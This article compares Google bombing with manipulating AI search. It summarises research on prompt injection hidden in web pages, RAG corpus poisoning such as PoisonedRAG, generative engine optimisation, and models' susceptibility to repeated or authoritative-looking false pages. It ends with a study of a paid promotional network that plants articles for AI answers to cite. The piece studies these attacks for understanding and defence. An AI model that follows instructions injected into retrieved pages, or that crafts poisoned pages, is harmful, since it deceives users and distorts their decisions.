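Google bombers also relied on the reputation of other sites, but they could not write on the White House site, so they had to label the biography through links from elsewhere. Someone who posts on Baijiahao or Reddit writes directly on a site that AI search already cites. One accepted post can replace those links, so the main obstacles are that site's account requirements and moderators.

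## What the model does with an irrelevant or false page

In a Google bomb, bloggers put the insult in their links, and Google's index attached it to the biography. The language model behind an AI search normally doesn't receive the wording of links to a page. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists what a search agent receives for each result: a web address, a title, a short extract and, when available, the text of the page. The list has no field for the words other sites use in their links, though those links may have helped put the page in the results.

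A model can receive anchor text if the service retrieves the page that contains the link. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, saved the text that Anthropic's page-fetching tool returns and found links in it with both their visible words and their addresses. If a blog post links the words "miserable failure" to the White House biography, those words could therefore reach a model, but as part of the blog post. If the service retrieves only the biography, the model does not receive them.

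The main difference from Google bombing is that an AI answer can repeat a label only if a page in the model's input states it or the model learned it in training. A ranked list could show the effect of hundreds of labels without showing any of the pages that contained them.

### "Miserable failure" in an AI search

Suppose someone types "miserable failure" into an AI search service. Nobody seems to have published a test of this query, so what follows is inferred from how the services work. The model may first turn the phrase into a search such as "miserable failure meaning", which would mostly return dictionary pages. If the search engine receives the original words instead, the answer depends on which pages come back.

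| Page in the model's input | Contains the phrase? | Names Bush? | What the answer could take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's official biography | No | Yes | Facts about his life and career |
| Article about the prank | Yes | Yes | An explanation of the Google bomb |
| Blog post that took part | Yes, as anchor text | Usually | The opinion that Bush is a miserable failure |
| Dictionary entry for "failure" | Perhaps | No | The meaning of the words |

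Google has discounted the bombers' links since 2007, so a search would return the biography only if that defence failed or the service used a search engine without one. The model would then have a two-word insult from the user and a respectful account of a president's career. It might explain the phrase as ordinary English and leave the page out, or summarise the biography because the service supplied it as a relevant result. The service could also cite the page without using it, much as services cited Liu and colleagues' posts more often than they mentioned the claims in them. The model could write that Bush was a miserable failure only by treating the page's presence in the results as evidence for the insult, because nothing in the page's text would support it.

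The real phrase is a poor test, however, because the prank is famous. A model was probably trained on articles about it and could name Bush without retrieving anything. The imaginary mayor is a better test. If 300 bloggers link "damp firework" to the mayor's official page, and the model's training ended before the joke began, nothing in the model's input connects the phrase to the mayor.

A model that retrieves an article about the prank will probably give an accurate account of how pranksters linked the phrase to Bush's biography, since the article contains the phrase, the name and the history. This may be the most likely outcome today, because Google's 2007 change led searches to return this kind of commentary. The AI answer would then mention Bush's name and the insult together, with an explanation.

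Only the bloggers' posts insult Bush. A model could repeat the insult as fact, attribute it to his critics or leave it out. A prankster who wanted the model to repeat it as fact would probably do better to write a page arguing that it is true than to link to the biography.

### How irrelevant text can still affect an answer

A model that receives the biography for "damp firework" or "miserable failure" ought to ignore it. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant statements make language models less accurate. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues investigated why in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026). They gave models sentences to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", and placed other text in front. A language model scores every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities, so the team measured how the added text changed the right word's score.

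| Text placed in front | Relation to the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | States the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Same kind of fact | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 |
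| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 |

The scores are logarithmic, so a fall of 2.3 divides the odds of "Berlin" against any word whose score stays the same by e^2.3, or about 10. The model may still answer "Berlin" if that word started far enough ahead. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement did, although the false statement presumably also raised the score of "Munich", which the table doesn't show.

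Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the lost accuracy to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence, and then contributed less to the right answer and more to words connected with that sentence. When the team blocked about ten heads per model from attending to the added text, the models recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

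All five models in the main analysis were small or old by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none had been further trained to follow users' requests, as chatbots are. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial service. For a Google bomber, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. An irrelevant page can weaken a correct answer, but the mayor's page can't supply the words "damp firework".

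A page on the same subject as the question can cause a different problem. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) calls a document distracting if it contradicts the right answer, offers facts that a reader could mistake for support, or discusses the people or things in the question without helping to answer it. If a user asks why critics called Bush a miserable failure, the Bush biography fits the last description, and a model might fill its answer with his achievements.

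Training a model to cope with such text is difficult. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. With one kind of distractor, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, lowered its scores on all eleven benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with an additional reward raised eight of them. But on the three benchmarks that ask questions about supplied documents, each score changed by less than three points, and two of the three fell.

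### Why a model may believe a false page

A false page that appears to answer the question gives the model something to repeat. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which pages won when two of them disagreed. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and took paragraphs from real web pages on both sides. A model received one paragraph for each side and had to choose an answer. The team then calculated

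win rate of a paragraph = comparisons in which the model sides with it / all its comparisons with opposing paragraphs

They also edited paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it slightly. Adding words from the question raised it, as did adding a sentence at the top to say that the text was about that question. In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs with embeddings closer to the question's had clearly higher win rates.

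A page that closely matches the question is also more likely to be retrieved. A manipulator who writes a page around a likely question could therefore raise both factors in P(retrieved) × P(mention given retrieved) with the same text. Google bombers raised only a page's ranking, without editing the page.

Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and removed web addresses and publication dates, so the models could not judge a paragraph by its publisher. They also told the models to use only the supplied text and answer yes or no, whereas a search service can describe a disagreement.

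Newer models do respond to a publisher's name when it is given. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models and found that they preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals. Every model also preferred a claim with a named source to one without. The models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Even when they could say that a question was unanswerable, most models usually chose one of the two conflicting claims. All the sources were invented, so the models were responding to the labels alone. These preferences may protect users against an anonymous forum post, but they could help a manipulator who invents an institute.

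*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how much one plausible false article lowers an agent's accuracy when the agent is free to look for others. Shah and Ozgur generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the software put one false article, written for the question's topic, at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops. The agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and remained confident in their wrong answers.

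The experiment's design favored the false article, because an agent had to combine several truthful articles to get a complete answer, while the false one may have offered a ready-made answer. The main comparison was also between a false article in first place and no false article, so it can't separate the effect of the article's position from that of its contents. The 18.2% figure is the share of correct answers, and the other answers did not necessarily all repeat the false claim. Even so, the agents had access to the evidence they needed and mostly failed to use it.

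### From a false page to a recommendation

A service can mention a claim in order to reject it. Chen, Ren and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested old spam techniques, counted an attempt as successful only if the final answer recommended what the manipulator was promoting. They wrote 44 tasks about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and ran each task on 13 models with six kinds of manipulated search results and once with clean results.

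Software replaced some of the ten results for the agent's first search with fabricated pages. This assumes that the manipulator has already gotten pages into the search results, so the findings below are closer to the probability of a mention once a page is retrieved than to a success rate on the open web.

| Manipulation | Results replaced | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
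| Hidden instructions to the model | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text presented as evidence | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Claim in the short extract but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Page from an apparently authoritative institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Apparently independent pages that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

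Part of the last two methods' advantage may come from using three pages, while the others used one. But the forged institution, a respectable-looking false page with nothing hidden from visitors, beat every hidden-text method with the same number of replaced results.

The choice of model mattered more than the subject of the task. Across all six methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted product or service, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, and the team suspects it relied on what it had learned in training.

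Relying on its training gives a model little protection when the subject is new. The same team asked models for add-ons to AI agent programs and planted three pages recommending an invented add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Claude was also cautious when the results were clean, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent program, or its add-ons in eight of ten tests.

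Counting only recommendations also misses smaller effects. When the chain of authority, review and forum post did not produce a recommendation, 15% of the answers still moved noticeably towards the manipulator's claim, compared with the answer from clean results. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the models under test, judged these shifts. The team checked a sample of its judgments against Claude Opus 4.7 and found complete agreement.

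### Ranking inside the answer

AI search still involves ranking in two places. The model receives its sources in some order, and its answer to a shopping question is often a ranked list. A manipulator can try to improve a page's place in either.

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimisation in a 2024 paper, *GEO*. They added statistics, quotations or citations to pages, or made the writing more fluent or authoritative, and reported that the pages became more visible in answers. They mainly measured visibility by how much of an answer's text was about a page. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) objected that this doesn't show which source a model prefers, since an answer can say a lot about a page it cites last. They also pointed out that the figures in *GEO* mostly fell once the measure took position into account.

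Puerto and colleagues retested these methods on more than 1,900 queries. They also tried combining the methods and adding a summary written for language models to the top of the page. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the change, rather than counting words. For comparison, they moved an unaltered page to the front of the sources in the model's input. The table gives the average number of places gained with GPT-4o-mini.

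| Type of query | Best rewriting method | Page moved to first position |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| General web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 |

Only three combinations of method and subject produced a statistically reliable gain, all of them for retail products or video games. The team counts 54 combinations, but the ten methods and six subjects in its results would make 60. No rewriting method worked reliably with Claude 3.5 Haiku. With GPT-4o-mini, adding statistics to pages about debates moved them down by an average of 0.80 places.

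The comparison favours position over rewriting, because the researchers could put the page first themselves. A real publisher would have to get a search engine to rank it there, so rewriting might still be easier. But the results do undermine the idea that a page's style can make up for a low position among the sources.

The average gain from rewriting also shrank towards zero as more pages in a list used the same method, because one page can only move up if another moves down. Google bombers could face the same kind of competition, as when Bush's supporters linked "miserable failure" to Michael Moore's website.

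*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect of order in product recommendations. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rank products from lists of Amazon search results. Without any manipulation, the last product in each list reached the top five 0% of the time.

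Chen, Ren and colleagues moved three planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the results for Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant effect of order. The two findings are compatible. A model that compares ten similar products may rely on their order, while a page with an unusual claim that fits the question may get into the answer from any position. Also, one test measured a product's place in a list, and the other measured whether the answer recommended it at all.

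Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, removed the effect of order by shuffling each list ten times and taking a product's or document's median rank. They compared 15 ways of changing its description, using 729 targets in lists of up to ten. Their measure was

normalised rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

If the Tarn 2 moved from sixth to fourth in a list of ten kettles, it would gain 2/9, or about 0.22. The best rewriting method, which combined all the stylistic changes, gained 0.125 on average with Llama 3.1 8B, or about 1.1 places in such a list. It raised the share of targets ranked first from 9% to 31%. An automated search that tried many additions and kept those the model ranked highest gained 0.179, or about 1.6 places.

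These gains are larger than C-SEO Bench would suggest, and even adding quotations and citations helped. The two benchmarks used different tasks. Nimase and colleagues asked models to rank every item, while Puerto's team asked for a recommendation or an answer with citations. GPT-4o-mini was also the hardest of the four models to influence in GEO-BENCH, and no method gained more than 0.099 with it.

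The details of a test can matter more than the method. Nimase and colleagues scored the same manipulated descriptions on the same model, first with the original developers' software and then with their own, and the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. A vendor's claim to raise a client's ranking by some percentage therefore means little without the exact prompt, model and list.

### Text that the model treats as an instruction

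An AI search service gives the model its own instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as text. The model has to distinguish commands from material for the answer. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing a command in a page, where the user may never see it. If the model follows the command, the page's author can change the model's behavior as well as the information it uses. Earlier researchers had used the technique to make Microsoft's Bing Copilot produce false summaries, insert hidden advertisements and leak information about its user.

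Google bombing had no counterpart to instructions written in a page's prose. Search engines followed a few fixed codes, such as nofollow, but Google could only index ordinary prose, not follow instructions in it about how to rank results.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) applied the technique to recommendations. They published pages about invented cameras and hid text from visitors on some of those pages. When Bing Copilot chose between an invented camera and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

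In another test, Bing always recommended both of two invented cameras until one camera's page included text meant to manipulate it. Bing then recommended that camera about two and a half times as often as the other, because it recommended the other less often than before. Someone manipulating an AI search can use their own page to attack a rival directly, for example by calling the rival's website unsafe, whereas a Google bomber could push a page down only by lifting something else above it.

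Nestaas and colleagues also found that the manipulative text could be on a different page from the one that listed the product. Of the new methods, this is the closest to a third-party label, because words on one page change how the model treats another. But the model has to receive both pages, whereas a search engine could count a blogger's link without showing the blog to anyone.

When four sellers competed, each did better by manipulating the model than by abstaining, whatever the others did. But when all four manipulated it, they all received fewer recommendations, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several manipulation attempts at once.

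In most of these tests, the researchers asked the service to search their own website, which guaranteed that their pages would appear. They reported the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protection.

In a later experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden instructions had the lowest success rate of any method. With Gemini 3 Flash, replacing those instructions with hidden text that looked like evidence raised the success rate from 2.3% to 18.2%.

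Caville and colleagues found the same difference in text that visitors could see. They saved the pages that two Claude models had found for questions about restaurants, hotels and tours, then edited one page to try to move a real business to first place in the answer. They kept the other pages and the page order the same. An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts and could revise the text after each answer. Visible claims and planted rankings put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible instructions. With the unedited pages, the business never came first in 160 repeat runs.

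The 12 trials of each kind covered only two questions, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. In the full set of 46 trials with Claude Sonnet 5, none succeeded on the first attempt, but 26% succeeded within 20 attempts. The need for repeated attempts helps explain why a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted all the manipulation in the endorsement study, where the manipulator used fixed pages and could not learn from the model's answers.

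## When several retrieved pages make the same claim

Google counted links from across its whole index as votes, whereas a language model receives only the few passages that a service retrieves. If those passages come from five pages and three of the pages make the same false claim, those three form a majority, no matter how many other pages on the web contradict them.

Agreement among retrieved pages is the closest thing in AI search to counting links as votes, but only a few pages can count. Once false pages fill all five places, a sixth adds nothing. A model also has no fixed formula for weighing agreement, so researchers have to measure its effect by experiment.

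### Five passages, from one false to all false

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false texts in three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They wanted a RAG system to give a chosen wrong answer to each of 100 questions per collection. Each text had to meet two conditions, which correspond to the two factors in P(retrieved) × P(mention given retrieved):

- **Retrieval condition:** the text is among the k passages most similar to the question. The team usually set k to 5.
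- **Generation condition:** the model gives the wrong answer when it receives this text alone.

The team started each text with the question itself so that the system would retrieve the text. To get the system to give the wrong answer, the team had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting that answer. One text reported that Tim Cook of Apple had joined OpenAI as its CEO.

The attack worked best when each text contained both the question and the 30 words. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, five such texts per question led Google's PaLM 2 model to give the wrong answer 97% of the time. The retriever always found texts that contained only the question, but they succeeded 3% of the time. It found about half of the texts that contained only the 30 words, and those succeeded 69% of the time.

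The 97% figure is weak evidence of how the model responds to a majority, because nearly all five passages it received were planted. In other tests, the team controlled how many of the five passages were false. The table compares those results with two simple rules the model might have followed.

| False passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Pick a passage at random | Follow the majority |
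|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The results fit neither a majority rule nor a proportional one. On Natural Questions, going from one false passage to two added 28 percentage points, but going from two to three, which creates a majority, added only 8. False passages also succeeded more often than their share of the input would predict. One reason is that they answered the question directly, while the genuine passages sometimes did not. Without any planted texts, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly.

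The attack's success depends on the number of planted texts relative to the number of passages retrieved. When the system retrieved five passages per question, the success rate rose until there were five planted texts per question, then levelled off. With five planted texts, the success rate fell as the system retrieved more passages. Even when it retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, and only a tenth of them were false, the false answer appeared 41% of the time.

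These rates slightly overstate the manipulator's success. Zou and colleagues counted any output that contained the wrong answer, even one that credited John Williams with *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". When they checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The models are also old, and they were instructed to answer from the supplied passages.

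### When one page is enough

The first row of the table shows that a manipulator doesn't always need a majority. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the manipulator to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Qian reran PoisonedRAG with one text per question and counted only answers that endorsed the false claim. PoisonedRAG succeeded 48.2% of the time, Qian's own method 57.5%, and Joint-GCG 62.8%, though Joint-GCG's text read much less naturally.

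Those tests used Llama 2, a model from 2023, but newer models can be vulnerable too. Shah and Ozgur found that a single false article misled GPT-5.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a partial explanation. They measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer before and after it received a suggested one. Their results fit a rule of this form:

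log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the prior odds a weight, w, of 1. In arithmetic tests on nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their prior odds. If a model starts with odds of 100 to 1 against a false answer and w is 0.4, the odds shrink to 100^0.4, or about 6 to 1, before the evidence has any effect.

The same rule makes a false claim more persuasive if the model already finds it plausible. Each repetition of the evidence had less effect than the last, much as in the PoisonedRAG table. Models also often adopted answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them, and in one set of logic problems they did so 93–100% of the time. These tests used reasoning problems, so the exact numbers may differ for web searches.

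If one page can win a question, a manipulator with a limited number of pages may do better to spread them across several questions. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, designed an attack on this principle. It tries to shift opinion on a subject by influencing answers to many related questions, and it maximises

coverage = related questions that at least one planted page shifts / all related questions

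A second page that shifts the answer to the same question doesn't increase the number of questions affected, whereas a second link always strengthened a Google bomb. Gong and colleagues report that their method needs 6.8 planted documents per 100 questions, compared with 500 for PoisonedRAG. This comparison overstates their method's advantage, because shifting an opinion is a different task from forcing one particular false answer.

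### Do models follow the majority?

Real search results usually contain some disagreement. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents that took a side. Four models' answers matched the majority of the documents on 68–73% of the questions. This is weak evidence of majority voting, because guessing would produce about 50% and the documents changed only 10–22% of the models' initial answers. Much of the agreement probably came from training on a web with similar majorities.

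Naphade then gave the models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer, using a sample of 200 questions. Different documents changed the answer in 63–68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70–77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew.

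The paraphrases had advantages besides repetition. GPT-4o wrote them, and earlier research found that models favour text written by language models. The different documents also varied in strength, with about three-quarters of the full collection offering only weak evidence. Still, the result gives no sign that the models valued additional sources more than additional paraphrases.

Repetition changed the models' answers less often when the input already contained one document on each side. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Repetition therefore probably works best for a low-competition query, where no retrieved page disagrees.

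Schuster and colleagues distinguished the number of sources making a claim from the number of times the claim appeared. They gave 13 models a fact from a government agency and a conflicting one from social media, each in a small table, and varied how they presented the social media claim.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
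| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

Two users who shared a table had little effect, while one user whose table appeared twice had almost as much effect as two users with a table each. The models were responding mainly to repeated text. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect but in most cases did not restore their original preference for the government agency.

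### Copies and independent reports

Two reports are independent if their authors gathered the information separately. If a hundred newspapers print the same news agency story, a careful reader counts one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet in the same sample. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Retrieved pages can therefore agree because they share a single source, even when nobody is manipulating them.

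The team then tested whether models discount copies. They wrote 80 false claims and asked four models whether each was true. The claims were about invented people, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Reports in the model's input | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
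| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so repetition made little difference. The small models accepted a claim less often with ten copies than with three.

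Copies from a single outlet did not sway Llama 3.2 here, but repetition by a single user did in Schuster and colleagues' test. Unlike the task here, that test made the models choose between two conflicting claims.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to detecting copies. It accepted three wordings more often than three identical texts, and it rejected every false claim when a note revealed the common source. But it could not determine whether the three wordings were independent. When a note called them rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%.

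The note seems to have worked as a general warning. With the note, the model accepted none of the claims when it saw three copies of a report, compared with 64% for a single report. Three copies are at least as good as one, so the model wasn't simply counting sources. It also rejected true claims about invented people.

Pages on the open web seldom come with such a note, so a service would have to detect copies itself. Google groups similar pages when it builds its index, but wording is easy to change. Metales and colleagues built a detector that compares five-word sequences. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. Removing exact duplicates also did nothing against PoisonedRAG, because its texts were worded differently.

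The team's other detector compares names, dates, figures and quotations instead:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

Suppose a second review of the Tarn 2 contains ten such items and seven also appear in the first review. Three of the ten are new, so its novelty is 0.3, and the detector flags anything below 0.4 as a copy. The detector caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent pairs. When the rewriting model added invented details, the detector caught 74%. It caught 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add their own details.

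Missed copies cause trouble for any rule that counts sources. If a detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

A rule that requires two independent sources would then accept the claim, so a manipulator gains by publishing more copies.

Neither detector addresses people who agree to promote a false claim and then write separate pages about it. Google bombers coordinated in much the same way, but their links shared a phrase and a target, which gave Google a pattern to look for. Separately written pages may have only the claim in common, just like honest independent reports.

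*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a research prototype that compares claims' authors, original sources and any AI models that produced them before counting the claims as corroboration. In eight control tests, including two with a shared source or model family, it correctly did not count the agreement. But it depends on records of a claim's origin, which a manipulator has an incentive to omit or falsify.

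### A well-known name

PageRank let a few prominent sites count for more than many blogs, and language models may similarly favour well-known names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al.) tested 12 models on pairs of articles with the same meaning but different publishers' names. Several models consistently favoured some publishers, and larger models usually had stronger preferences.

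The models' preferences for particular sources depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. In another test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 news events. Swapping the publishers' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist publishers.

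A famous name did not help in every task. When Metales and colleagues attributed their false reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, no model accepted them more often than when they were attributed to invented outlets. Two models accepted identical copies less often under the famous names, perhaps because rival agencies rarely publish the same text. Results may differ between tasks because choosing the better of two articles is not the same as deciding whether a claim is true.

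A manipulator can also claim support that doesn't exist. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopted a false answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it was only the user's belief. The prompt merely described these sources, which included an expert, a reference work and several independent sources that agreed. A single web page could likewise state that several laboratories had tested the Tarn 2, whereas a Google bomber needed links from real pages.

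### Being found and being believed

Publishing the same claim on several pages can make it more likely to be retrieved and, once it is retrieved, more likely to be repeated by the model. The Tarn 2 shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose each page has a 25% chance of reaching the model, and the model responds to one to five such pages at the rates measured on Natural Questions.

| Pages published | Chance that at least one is retrieved | Chance of a mention |
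|---|---|---|
| One page | 25% | 12% |
| Five near-copies, of which the search engine keeps one | 25% | 12% |
| Five near-copies, always retrieved together | 25% | 25% |
| Five different pages, retrieved independently | 76% | 48% |

When near-copies of a page are always retrieved together, the extra copies only make the answer more likely to repeat the claim once they are retrieved. They have similar embeddings and match the same queries, so the extra four don't reach anyone the first would have missed. Five different pages also make it more likely that at least one is retrieved. That accounts for about 25 of the 36 percentage points they add to the chance of a mention, and agreement among the pages accounts for the other 11. Real pages about the same kettle would not be fully independent, so the benefit for retrieval would be smaller.

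Zhang and colleagues' tests on research agents showed both effects when the team altered three pages instead of one.

Claims can also be repeated in training data, which changes the model before anyone asks a question. Metales and colleagues cite a study by Churina and colleagues that continued training models on text with a growing share of false claims. The models' answers changed much more often as that share rose. In Metales and colleagues' own simulation, however, a small model learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy of a false claim, compared with 83% when it trained on each claim once.

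If a model learned the claim in training, it is more likely to mention it even when the search doesn't retrieve it, so removing the manipulator's pages from the search index would not remove the claim from the model.

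## Manipulation found in deployed AI search

Vendors in China openly sell placement in AI answers. They write promotional articles for clients and publish them through accounts they control, on sites that AI search services read. Tang and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Georgia Institute of Technology, traced one such network up to October 2026 and then checked whether AI services cited it. They studied 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion.

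### Tracing a paid network

The team started by paying a vendor to publish two articles about a company that doesn't exist. This gave them two accounts that had certainly published for money, one on the video and article site Bilibili and one on a platform called 360kuai. They then worked outwards from the names of the vendor's clients:

1. They collected an account's articles and had a language model pick out the brands that the articles promoted.
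2. They dropped generic terms and well-known brands, because searching for those would bring up many unconnected writers.
3. They searched Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao for the remaining names and listed every account that had used one in a title.
4. They accepted an account if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were writing for several clients, sharing a title with another account that promoted the same client, and writing about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
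5. They repeated the process with the accounts they had accepted.

As with a Google bomb, only the pattern across many pages gives the network away.

Both totals are inferred, except for the two articles the team bought. To test the team's rule for accepting accounts, a person read the articles of 72 accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network and 7 did not. The rule had accepted 60 of the 65, but also 5 of the 7. So 92.3% of the accepted accounts were correct, compared with 90.3% if the rule had accepted all 72. The rule finds most of the network's accounts, but the test is too small to show how well it excludes accounts outside the network.

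The article count is also uncertain. Only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the title, and software classified the rest, mostly from their wording. A person agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement. However, the team estimates that it found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts its method could reach, so the network may well be larger.

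### Shared titles and shared weeks

This network promotes ordinary goods and services, such as liver tablets, bicycles and exam courses, whereas search spam in China has mostly promoted gambling, pornography and counterfeits. Its main product is the "listicle", an article about which brand is best that ranks several and puts the client at the top. Listicles grew from 16% of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

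Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median one on Bilibili has 9 followers. One account, named like a news outlet, had 3 followers and had published 915 articles for 44 clients. The vendor evidently expects search engines and AI services to find the articles.

The accounts reuse one another's titles. The team found 478 title templates that each appeared on at least ten articles. The most common, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. When two accounts on different platforms regularly shared titles, the second usually published its copy about half an hour after the first.

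To test whether the accounts also coordinated their timing, the team calculated

overlap = weeks when the account and another account both post about a client / weeks when the account posts about that client

The median for Bilibili's lesser-known clients was 61.5%. When the team shifted each account's calendar by a random amount, which kept its rhythm but broke any coordination, the median fell to 29.4%. The test is partly circular, because the team used same-day posting as one of the criteria for including accounts in the study. But when the team removed the accounts that had qualified on that criterion alone, 101 of 174 clients still had more overlap than chance would explain.

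Unlike Google bombers, the network's writers don't need identical wording, because a retriever can match articles by meaning.

### From the network to the answers

The team then put nine shopping questions to nine AI services, including Baidu's Wenxin, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, usually three times each. They attributed the cited pages to the network in three ways, each broader than the last.

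| Level | A page counts if | All nine services | Wenxin | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Extended | It also counts if its title matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Broad | It also counts if it names the client that the question concerns | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |

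The true share probably lies between the two levels, because the strict level misses copies on other sites and the broad level includes honest reviews of the client. The team based its questions on the network's own titles, so the share applies only to questions the network had targeted. The share would be much lower across everything people ask these services.

Wenxin's high figures are consistent with its frequent citation of Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao, where the network has many accounts. Baijiahao supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations. Most of the other services reached the network's articles through copies on other sites.

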